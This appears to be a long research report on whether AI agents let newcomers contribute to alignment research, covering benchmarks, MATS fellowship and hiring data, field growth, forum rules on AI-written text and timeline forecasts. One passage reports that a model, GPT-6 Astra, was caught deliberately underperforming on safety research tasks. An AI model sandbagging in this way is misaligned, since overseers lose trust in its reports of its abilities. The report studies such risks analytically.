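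Even good benchmarks stop being informative above a certain score. Chen and colleagues took methods from different places on the deception leaderboard and tested them in open-ended conversations, scored from 1 (safest) to 10. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, one in the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. This covers few methods, but the gains between the middle and the top of the leaderboard don't seem to have improved safety in these conversations. The comparison with human experts used the same benchmarks, so some of the agents' lead may not reflect real improvement either.

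AI agents can also build benchmarks, though so far they do it much better with detailed human direction. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent create tests of research ability and revise them over ten rounds. Working alone, the agent chose its own topic and produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so the test is almost useless for telling strong models apart. People then gave the agent a topic, either in one sentence or in a detailed specification with a list of sources.

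| Topic | Opus 5's score, one-sentence direction | Opus 5's score, detailed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether authors' replies answer a reviewer's criticism | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 | 84.4 |

Lower scores mean harder tests. AI judges checked that the tests were valid, since an agent could otherwise make a test hard by making it impossible. The comparison included only one run without direction, and each test had just ten tasks. The detailed direction also came with better sources, so it isn't clear which of the two helped. None of the tests concerned alignment.

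A newcomer can easily suggest testing whether models judge rebuttals well, but it takes experience to know which records to use, what a correct answer looks like and how a model might cheat. If this carries over to alignment, expertise would remain valuable for choosing measures, and under the multiplicative model that value would grow with the number of agents. That would help incumbents most at first, though newcomers who know a relevant subject, such as the psychology of lying, could compete.

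### Work that is hard to score

Benchmarks may come to cover more alignment work. In the post on AISafetyResearchBench, frmsaul proposes one large benchmark of AI systems' ability to do safety research, to replace today's many small ones. It hasn't been built yet, but it is meant to show researchers which tasks they can hand to which models. It might also reveal models that underperform on purpose. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. Newcomers would find such underperformance hard to spot, because a deliberately mediocre experiment looks much like a model's best attempt.

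Such a benchmark would create some work for people, since somebody has to write the tasks, and frmsaul mentions two small companies that already specialise in this. It would also speed up the automation of whatever it measures. Some questions can't be scored, such as whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models, because nobody can run that test until those models exist.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work give an idea of how agents do on tasks that have no ready-made score. None of the models in Hong's November round met the standard for employees, and an example from October suggests why. Hong and colleagues showed Claude Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch's graphic style and asked it to design a graphic. The model crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart. Epoch would have rejected or revised all the work from the October round if a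 person had submitted it, so someone still had to find and fix the mistakes.

This weakens the argument that many attempts can replace taste. Without a score, an agent with 150 ideas has to use its judgment to choose among them. GPT-6 Astra, which mistook a flaw in its pilot experiment for a key finding, would probably choose badly. So a person has to choose, and that person's judgment limits the result.

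As AI models improve, researchers hand tasks over to them. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the October tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Making charts is a typical job for a new research assistant. Most of the remaining work requires judgment, so it is harder to assign to someone in their first month.

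### The missing trial of novices and experts

No published trial appears to have compared novices and experts who both use AI on alignment problems. Chen and colleagues recruited only experienced people and didn't let them work with the agents. The experiments that did compare novices with experts used other tasks, such as building a website or drafting a patent. Comparing the two groups on alignment problems would show more clearly than any existing study whether AI can turn newcomers into useful alignment researchers.

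A good trial would have three groups: experts with at least a year in alignment research and a published paper, novices with a technical or scientific background but no experience in it, and AI agents working without human direction. All three groups would get the same agents and computing budget, and enough time to revise their work after seeing results. Each person would do three tasks over four days.

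The first task would have a score, as in the August study, with the final result measured on a benchmark nobody had seen. In the second, participants would read a polished paper written by an agent and decide whether its conclusion holds. The organisers would plant a flaw in some of the papers so that they would know the right answer.

The third task would be to design a benchmark for a failure that no existing benchmark measures. The organisers could grade it by letting agents train models against each participant's benchmark, then checking in a separate audit whether the models' behaviour had improved. This is slow, but it doesn't rely on experts' opinions of one another's designs.

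Each task could come out differently, and the agents-only group is what makes the results interpretable.

| Result on a task | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Agents alone do as well as both human groups | More people would add little to this kind of work |
| Novices match experts, and both beat agents alone | AI has opened the task to newcomers |
| Experts beat novices, who only match agents alone | AI mainly helps incumbents here |
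| Experts beat novices, who beat agents alone | Newcomers are useful already, and training could make them more so |

If experts outperformed novices by half a standard deviation, the trial would need about 63 people in each human group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 28 in each, the number of experts in the August study, it could reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. At $150 an hour, four days of 63 experts' time would cost about $300,000. Adding groups that work without AI would show how much AI narrows the gap, but the trial would then need about 126 people in each of four groups. Many programmers already refuse to work without AI.

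The organisers should also record how long experienced reviewers need to check each result. They could retest the novices after six months of mentoring, using new papers with new flaws. If the novices had caught up with the experts, a funder could work out what it costs to train someone who adds something the agents can't.

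## Hiring, training and growth in alignment research

Training newcomers makes sense only if someone will employ them afterwards. The field's records show how many people try to enter, how many get a place and what employers look for. Most cover AI safety more broadly, because nobody seems to count alignment researchers separately.

### How many people work in the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the most detailed count, estimates that about 600 people work in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time jobs count as one. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

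The author reached the technical figure by listing 70 organisations and guessing from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications how many people at each one worked on safety. A curve fitted to the results from 2010 onwards gives growth of 21% a year.

That rate is probably too low, because the method counts each organisation at its present size for every year since its founding. A group that began with one person in 2015 and now has ten counts as ten throughout, which overstates the field's earlier size. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 estimates gives 26% a year, which is probably too high, because the earlier count missed some organisations that already existed. The true rate may well lie between the two. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is harder to believe, since the fitted curve for that group rises only about 30% a year.

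The count still misses some organisations, as well as company employees who spend only part of their time on safety. One reader judged from past corrections that the true number could be 50% to 100% higher.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. If growth continued at 21% to 26%, there would now be about 730 to 760 technical staff. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, mention "a few thousand researchers" without explaining the figure, which may include part-time researchers and students. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that the AI companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

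### More safety papers, some of them relabelled

The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of staff. The three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to mid-2026. An AI model classified 2,328 of them as safety research based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
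| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the yearly number rose more than fifteenfold, while technical staff roughly doubled. Coding agents can't have started this growth, because the steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024, before many researchers used them. The attention that followed ChatGPT's release is a more likely cause.

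Some of the growth may come from papers that would have appeared anyway but now mention safety in the abstract. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had one. Researchers with no known link therefore wrote about 85% of the additional papers.

Many of these outsiders must have taken up new questions, so the relabelled share is probably well below 85%. About 61% of all the safety papers concern interpretability (how a model produces its answers), alignment training, or robustness to inputs designed to cause mistakes. Researchers worked on versions of all three before the safety label became popular. If outsiders choose these topics as often as everyone else does, their papers on these topics make up about half of the growth. That is a reasonable upper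 limit on relabelling, though nobody has measured the actual share.

Some work also stops being called alignment research as it becomes part of mainstream machine learning. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes this happening to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers.

The conference figures leave out the preprints and forum posts in which safety organisations publish much of their work. They include only nine papers on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. They are best read as a measure of how far established machine-learning researchers, who usually have jobs already, have moved into safety.

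### The usual route in

People without such a job usually go through several training programmes. Kairos and Constellation describe a typical path: an online course from BlueDot Impact, the technical bootcamp ARENA, a research project with SPAR, which people can do remotely and part-time, and then MATS, a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London. The next step is a junior research job.

MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for 10 to 12 weeks and pays for housing, meals and computing. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months. Fellows who do well leave with a paper and a reference from someone employers know.

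Applications have grown faster than places. This table combines figures from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* with what MATS has published about individual cohorts.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2025 | 878 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | about 120 | about 100 |

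Applications to MATS rose by 52% from summer 2025 to summer 2026, while places rose by about 22%. AI may have made it easier to apply, but MATS also shortened its application form and had recently started to advertise. The programme has since moved from two cohorts a year to three, which adds places that the summer figures don't include.

MATS mentors had an average of 1.7 fellows each in summer 2025 and about 1.2 a year later. These figures are approximate, and MATS may have other reasons to keep groups small, but nothing in them suggests that AI lets mentors take on more people. MATS seems to lack mentors whose research plans its selection committee rates highly, rather than volunteers in general. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to be mentors for that cohort, about twice as many as took part.

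MATS reports 631 alumni and says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. About 10% have co-founded a safety organisation, and new organisations need junior staff.

These results don't show how much the fellowship contributed, because a programme that accepts about 6% of applicants picks people who might have found jobs anyway. MATS could learn more by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list. In a 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. AI can help people improve their skills, but it can't help much with connections or references.

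Across the field, many more people are getting some research experience than can currently be employed. Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If technical staff grow by 21% to 26% a year and non-technical staff by 30%, the field adds only about 300 jobs a year, or one for every seven or eight fellows. This ratio probably overstates the gap, since some people do several fellowships, others go back to a degree, and the staff count is probably too low.

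### Whether computing money is replacing skill

MATS has quickly increased what fellows can spend on computing. The monthly figures below treat a 12-week programme as three months.

| Cohort | Stipend per month | Computing budget per month |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | $6,400 | up to $8,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical | $6,400 | up to $16,000 |
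| Summer 2027 | $6,400 | $8,000 |

The maximum for technical fellows doubled between autumn 2026 and winter 2027, to two and a half times their stipend. But MATS advertises $24,000 for the whole summer 2027 programme, which is back to $8,000 a month, so the winter figure may not be the start of a trend.

These are also limits on spending, and fellows have to justify what they use. In early 2026, when the limit was $12,000 for the whole programme, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that most fellows spent far less. Agents may have increased spending since then. At the $22 per agent-hour that Anthropic reported for its weak-to-strong study, $16,000 pays for one agent running continuously for a month.

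Fellows still have to pass a demanding selection before they get any funding, so money doesn't seem to be replacing skill as the requirement for entry. The cost falls mainly on people outside the programmes. Kidd says applicants do much better if they have earlier research to show. People who have to pay for their own agents will find it harder to produce any. Small computing grants for people who haven't yet applied might therefore open the field to more people than larger budgets for those already accepted.

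### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed. Many talented juniors were arriving, but technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise them, since each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. Even employers with money to hire therefore waited for people who needed little supervision. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a colleague whose judgment they knew.

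The interviewees also said that senior engineers used AI far better than junior ones. Seniors noticed when generated code was poorly designed and told the AI how to fix it, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work that others had planned.

MATS divides researchers into three types. "Connectors" turn a theoretical idea about AI risk into a new line of experiments. "Iterators" run and improve experiments within an existing line. "Amplifiers" manage people and projects so that a team can grow. In research on lying, a connector might work out how to create a model that lies for a known reason, for others to study. Iterators would then test ways of stopping the lying, and an amplifier would keep ten of them from duplicating one another's work.

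The types come from an earlier MATS report, published in 2024 and based on 31 interviews.

| Type | Demand in 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | Highest overall | Still high, but AI expected to take over much of their daily work |
| Connectors | Few openings, since most already led their own group | Expected to become more valuable within two years |
| Amplifiers | Highest in organisations of about 10 to 30 people | Growing |

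MATS did not formally check how well the 2024 report had predicted hiring. In a comment on the newer report, it said that the types still seemed useful, but that companies now wanted iterators with exceptional research taste or some of a connector's abilities. A commenter worried that the predicted jobs for connectors and amplifiers might never appear, which is a serious risk for someone choosing what to learn. Connectors start new projects, and a field needs far fewer people to start projects than to carry them out, unless agents carry out most of the work.

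The interviews are fairly weak evidence. One person conducted them all and summarised their impressions without saying how many interviewees held each view. MATS trains entrants, so it benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are crucial to hiring. It has less reason to exaggerate the finding that employers will want fewer juniors, so that finding is more credible.

The claim about senior engineers also needs better evidence. At the software company described earlier, juniors increased their output about as much as seniors did. Managers may be noticing differences in quality that don't show up in output. But programmers have misjudged AI's effect on their own work, so managers could also be wrong about its effect on other people's work.

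Internal headcount limits also restricted hiring at some large organisations, even though they had enough people to supervise new staff. Jobs working on the safety of finished products are also hard for outsiders to get, because AI companies mostly fill them with engineers who already know their systems.

### The case for a lower barrier

Kidd is more hopeful about AI's effect on entry, arguing in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that coding agents will gradually lower the minimum technical skill people need to contribute. Some companies already let candidates use AI in coding interviews. Young people may even have an advantage, because they have used the newest tools constantly and some experienced engineers have not.

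Hiring is also growing quickly in places. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, was doubling. MATS also admits a varied group of people, with a median age of 27. About one in five has no bachelor's degree, and about 15% have a doctorate.

Application records provide some evidence that coding skill matters less than selectors used to think. MATS (2026) found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the people admitted. The pattern held across three cohorts. Coding may still matter, because most people who got in had good scores, and small differences between good programmers may not matter. But a strict cut-off may well have excluded some people who would have done well.

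The same analysis recommended giving the coding test little or no weight. By autumn 2026, applicants for experimental research faced different tests. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an account by a successful applicant, describes one in which candidates wrote evaluations of AI-generated output with help from an AI assistant. Another tested research taste by asking candidates to propose explanations for a fictional result and decide which to check first.

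One applicant with no machine-learning experience joined a project led by OpenAI's safety team, but they had studied mathematics and computer science, co-written two mathematics papers and worked as a software engineering intern. Even so, eight of the nine research groups they applied to turned them down. MATS explicitly welcomes people without a machine-learning background, but this case suggests that they need strong research ability in another field instead.

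Kidd and the employers disagree less than they seem to. Kidd is mainly describing the skill needed to contribute, while the employers were describing what it takes to get hired. AI can lower the skill needed to contribute without creating more jobs. Kidd accepts that managers find it very hard to hire people who meet their standards, and warns that iterators who don't learn to manage people and AI systems risk being left behind. Kidd also expects demand to shift most towards amplifiers, whereas the technical employers expected connectors to gain. This difference matters for newcomers because management is easier to learn in another industry than inventing a research programme.

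Competition for jobs also appears to be increasing. Kidd estimates that MATS applications are growing by 40% to 70% a year and the field by about 25%. If applications grow by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, the number of applicants per job doubles in about four years.

### Jobs outside research

Some organisations have the opposite problem when they hire for non-research roles. Kairos and Constellation say that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified people, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants but at most five who meet the main requirements. They describe a shortage of "generalists", such as programme managers, recruiters, founders and people who run organisations. About seven fellowships train people for non-research jobs and were expected to produce around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with 2,000 or more from research programmes.

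Kairos and Constellation claimed that generalists are harder to find than researchers, but did not claim that they are more valuable. They based this view partly on conversations with about 30 senior people in the field. They were also announcing a new programme for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

Part of the shortage may come from how organisations hire. Employers want generalists who already know AI safety well, and experienced managers from other industries often don't know how to show that they do. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Employers might fill such posts sooner by teaching an experienced manager about the field than by continuing to look for someone with experience in both management and AI safety.

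AI could make this imbalance worse. Kairos and Constellation think safety research may be automated sooner than most other work, and that additional researchers already contribute less than they used to, especially outside the top tenth. If they are right, AI assistance could increase employment in the wider field without adding many alignment researchers. But managers can also help the field take on more researchers. If a programme manager does five hours a week of a senior researcher's planning and hiring, the senior researcher can spend those hours reviewing a junior's work.

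### Screening AI-written work

Many people have entered alignment research by publishing something good on a forum, which requires no job or contacts. Forums now get so much AI-written text that they have changed their rules.

LessWrong, where a lot of alignment research first appears, has a policy against first-time writers using any AI-generated text. In 2026, it also tightened the rules for established users, who now have to put AI-written text in labelled blocks. Software rejects a post if the rest of it scores too high on an AI detector. Moderators had previously enforced the rules fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on everyone else, so the change removes one advantage incumbents had.

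The rules cover prose but not research. Authors can freely publish AI-written code, and they can use facts and arguments that AI helped them find, as long as they write about them in their own words. A newcomer could therefore have an agent run a whole experiment and still publish it. The moderators want authors to be able to explain why they believe a claim when readers ask. Writing the post themselves makes this more likely, though someone can describe an agent's result fluently without noticing what is wrong with it.

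The Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety groups announce their work, leaves readers to do more of the judging of AI-written posts. At first it asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial uses, while others posted low-effort AI text and said they had edited it heavily. Since July 2026, the forum has automatically labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, using a detector called Pangram (EA Forum, 2026). Authors can dispute a label. AI-written posts can still be good. In a discussion of the proposal *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed*, one commenter cited a good post that two people had produced by dictating detailed ideas about animal welfare technology to an AI.

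Fellowships face the same problem with applications. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that staff ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the summer 2026 applications. Of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyse, 37% had at least one answer that looked AI-written. On the question that most people answered, mentors shortlisted 9.7% of applicants whose text looked human and 5.1% of those whose text looked AI-written.

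MATS could not tell whether reviewers had penalised AI-written text or those applications were weaker anyway. The detector also makes mistakes, perhaps more often with people who use AI to correct their English. MATS therefore recommended telling applicants more clearly what they may use AI for. A clear rule would be fairer to people who have no friend in the field to ask and now have to guess.

AI also does much of the reading of applications. In the same cohort, an AI model screened the applications and then scored them against set criteria. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached mentor review and 126 got an offer. AI screening saves mentors much time and lets a programme consider more people than its staff could read about, but an unusual applicant has to score well with an AI model before any mentor sees their work. MATS could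 estimate how many strong applicants the model rejects by mixing a small random sample of its rejections, unlabelled, into the applications that mentors review.

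## Forecasts of AI-assisted safety research capacity

The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Someone who starts training now will be looking for jobs during that period, so the value of training them depends on what AI can do by then. Most forecasters expect AI to take over running experiments first. They disagree about what will limit research after that, and so about whom or what to fund.

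### Research at the level of top experts

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making very powerful AI safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people, who are "slow, and scarce", safety will fall behind. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an idea from the researcher Jan Leike. Such a system would safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and it could then help build one.

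Carlsmith argues that how safely people can delegate a kind of research to AI depends largely on how well they can evaluate it. The easiest tasks to evaluate are those where people only have to check whether a number went up. Ordinary science is harder, because people have to judge whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they have a good record of doing so. Conceptual research is harder still, because people can only test it by thinking it over, which rarely settles questions in philosophy or political debate. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like ordinary science, so AI agents could do that part first and then run many experiments on ways to evaluate the conceptual part.

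A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on LessWrong objected that ordinary science needs conceptual thinking too. For example, an agent that tests whether a model lies needs a view on what counts as a lie. Carlsmith replied that people still evaluate biology and physics fairly well, and that companies have commercial reasons to solve the same problem in other sciences.

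People might still be needed after an alignment MVP is built. Carlsmith distinguishes it from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is sound and done safely. Before then, people could review work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. Experts would also be useful as teachers, because the field is young and few people can give AI systems feedback on their research.

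Beginners may be less useful in either role. AI can help people evaluate work beyond their own ability, but Carlsmith doubts it could help average workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judge new research in string theory. Most people who enter alignment research, however, know far more about it than those workers know about string theory. Much of the case for training newcomers depends on how much expertise a reviewer needs when AI is helping, which is still an open question.

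Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in the UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about evaluation. They argue that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone, because many alignment tasks are "fuzzy" and hard to supervise. People also make mistakes on such tasks, but the paper gives reasons to expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. One reason is that a safety assessment could rest on far more studies than before, and those studies could depend on one another in ways that are hard to spot.

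Suppose five studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if the only thing that could be wrong is a benchmark they all used. Agents built on the same model may well miss the same flaws, which is a reason to want human reviewers with varied training, such as a statistician and a psychologist, who are less likely to do so.

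### Execution first, judgment later

Cotton-Barratt expects empirical alignment research to become automated without special effort, because it needs much the same abilities that companies are already building to automate their other AI research. Funders therefore have little reason to speed it up and more reason to pay for what it will lack, especially good measures of alignment for AI agents to aim at. If researchers are better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment, optimising hard for the best available score could give worse results than following their best guess about training.

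Conceptual research will probably take longer to automate, since it gives no clear signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting examples of good conceptual work for AI to learn from and building benchmarks of conceptual ability. If AI could do conceptual research well, people would be close to solving alignment, because the AI could then work out how to automate the rest of the research. Until then, empirical research and direct work on particular systems mainly help avoid a catastrophe.

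*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives dates for a similar sequence. A task is easier to automate if people can specify it precisely and check the result with little effort, if feedback comes quickly, if AI has plenty of similar work to learn from, and if the task doesn't combine many fields. Africa uses these properties to sort research into four categories.

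| Work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard benchmark on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Steady gains, faster where trial and error can replace intuition |
| Formalisation | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as productive with AI, but no sudden change within 18 months |
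| Strategic judgment | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably automated last |

Africa thinks formalisation already limits most of the research programmes, since people working on three of the five say they haven't found the right precise questions. As running experiments gets cheaper, the choice of question matters more, and so do the senior people who choose well. Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity and instead support open-ended technical work, formalisation, and tools that let experienced researchers direct many agents. With low confidence, Africa also suggests hiring large numbers of people with good research taste.

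Nine months later, the forecast for execution looks reasonable. In Africa's middle scenario, AI could handle tasks about two days long by October 2026. OpenAI's automated intern can now do tasks of roughly that length, although OpenAI's agents still fail at many shorter research tasks.

The claim about senior judgment is harder to assess. In the study Anthropic published in August, experts' starting ideas did not improve the agents' results. Chen and colleagues caution that their 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at leading AI companies may have more time and resources to develop ideas. People also gave the agents their benchmarks, and Africa classes benchmark design as part of formalisation. Senior judgment may therefore be becoming less valuable for inventing methods and more valuable for deciding what the methods should achieve.

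*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 15 interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to reject the bad ones. If they are right, alignment research needs people who can recognise bad ideas, and newcomers who mainly contribute more ideas will add little.

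Building a career on judgment is also risky. Africa suggests that research taste may be ordinary reasoning plus a lot of searching, in which case AI could acquire it suddenly. A better way of checking alignment claims could also make formalisation more like open-ended technical work, where Africa expects AI to improve sooner.

### Institutions as the limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, argues that progress in alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold back useful automated research more than a lack of intelligence does. It disputes an assumption behind some plans for automated alignment, that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and so keep pace with the risks. On this assumption, some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of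 6 to 12 months, in which case work by today's newcomers would matter little compared with what agents produce later.

Alignment organisations already face barriers of this kind. Internal headcount limits stop some large organisations from hiring people they could supervise. One method discovered by Anthropic's agents made no clear difference in the company's own training system. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of hiring evidence, adds that research managers are particularly hard to find and that only a few dozen people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, too few for the field's needs.

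Setting up an organisation also takes time, which matters a great deal if the critical period is short. If the period lasted nine months and a laboratory needed six of them to hire reviewers and decide who may use its internal models and what evidence it will accept, it would have only three months left for research that anyone could act on. Funders who expect a critical period therefore have a reason to pay for managers and reviewers before it starts.

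AI as capable as a top researcher could probably also do much of the work of managing projects and assessing grants. But someone in charge would still have to give it access to sensitive systems and act on its advice, and a company that doesn't trust its agents may refuse to do either.

### The case for training newcomers anyway

Today's juniors are the field's main source of future supervisors. MATS Research, whose interviewees described the shortage of supervisors, wants to train people who can work with increasing autonomy and "eventually mentor others". If funders respond to that shortage by training fewer people, they will prolong it. This argument is a good answer to Africa's advice only if newcomers learn to judge research, rather than spend three months implementing a mentor's plan, which is the work Africa expects agents to take over.

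Sceptics can reply that a junior needs months of supervision before being able to supervise anyone else. Programmes could save supervision time by finding out sooner who is likely to become independent. Some employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let organisations assess four or five times as many candidates. Both groups could be right, since a month may be enough to reject most candidates but not to identify the best.

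Some newcomers may also ease the shortage without becoming senior researchers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a great research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher. Someone who has managed projects in another industry could take on planning and staff problems fairly soon, giving senior researchers more time to review experiments.

Another argument for newcomers is that they bring new research agendas, but the usual training programmes give them limited room to do so. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collects projects from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and treats them as bets by senior people on which topics to train the next researchers in. Graduates then face similar pressure from job and funding incentives, which discourage ambitious research according to *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026).

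New agendas don't always help the field, either. One person who replied to Braun thought that mechanistic interpretability, which studies models' inner workings, had probably harmed AI safety by drawing in people who could have done more useful work. They added that its ambitious tone had made the research worse. This is one person's view of a large research area, but funders who want new agendas have to accept that many will fail. Paying newcomers to work on their own questions would test this argument better than assigning them to existing projects. Established scientists from other fields may be the best candidates, since they already know how to run a research programme.

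AI may also help newcomers develop judgment. Researchers learn which ideas are promising partly by seeing their own ideas fail, and agents let a student test in a month what might once have taken a year. However, in the trial with patent lawyers, AI improved the judgment of seniors but not, on average, that of juniors. A student who lets an agent run an experiment and explain the result may learn little from either. Mentors could ask students to write down what they expect before each run and to try explaining any surprise before they ask the agent. This takes almost no effort, and mentors could use the written predictions to check whether a student's judgment was improving.

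### If AI researchers arrive in 2027

The case for newcomers depends on their having time to learn. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, greatly shortened its estimate of the time remaining. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.

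This milestone is slightly less drastic for human researchers than it sounds, because it compares AI alone with people alone. Suppose the AI alone could produce 100 units of useful research, the people alone 40, and both together 120. The company would choose the AI if it had to pick one, but the people would still add 20 units. The forecast also concerns AI research in general, and people might add more in conceptual alignment work if that is harder to automate.

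The main evidence for the change was METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI assistance alone makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method.

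The *AI 2027* group's forecasts change so quickly that they are hard to plan around. In February the group judged that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later raised this figure to about 75% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their estimates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. By November they considered the speedup from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario.

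*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that other forecasters, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, have also become more pessimistic about the time left, though many sceptics remain. But these forecasters were reacting to the same METR report about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had found something new.

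A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how such a change affects the value of training. Suppose that people's alignment work stops being useful after one, four or ten years, and that someone who trains for *L* years contributes from the end of training until that date. A funder who expects a later date gives the three possibilities probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, while one who expects an earlier date gives them 60%, 25% and 15%.

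| Length of training | Expected useful years, slower expectations | Expected useful years, faster expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 year | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Every kind of training loses value, and the five-year path loses the most, about 70%. For training that takes a year or more, all the remaining value comes from cases where people stay useful beyond 2027. Such training can still be worth funding, but mainly in case the forecast is wrong. It would also be valuable if governments or companies slowed AI development, as Lifland and colleagues urge.

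The table weights every year of work equally. If the last year before AI takes over counted five times as much, because people would then be deciding which systems to trust, the three-month course would rise from 2.9 to about 6.3 under the faster expectations, the one-year course from 2.1 to 3.7, and the five-year path from 0.8 to about 1.4. The shortest course gains most because only its students would be ready if AI took over after one year. The forecast therefore strongly supports short programmes for people who already have relevant skills, but it gives weaker support for telling a student six months from finishing a PhD to leave.

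Some recent programmes are already short. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes how, within about a week of getting the money, the organisers filled a two-week course for 30 people who want to start AI safety organisations. A programme that can start so quickly can also change its subject quickly, which is useful if nobody knows which skills people will need in a year. However, two weeks is too short to teach research judgment.

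### An illustrative calculation of capacity

The forecasts differ partly over whether more people would add any useful research. A simple calculation can show when they would. Take the estimated 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and suppose that the number grows by 21% a year for three years. That gives

600 × 1.21³ ≈ 1,060 people.

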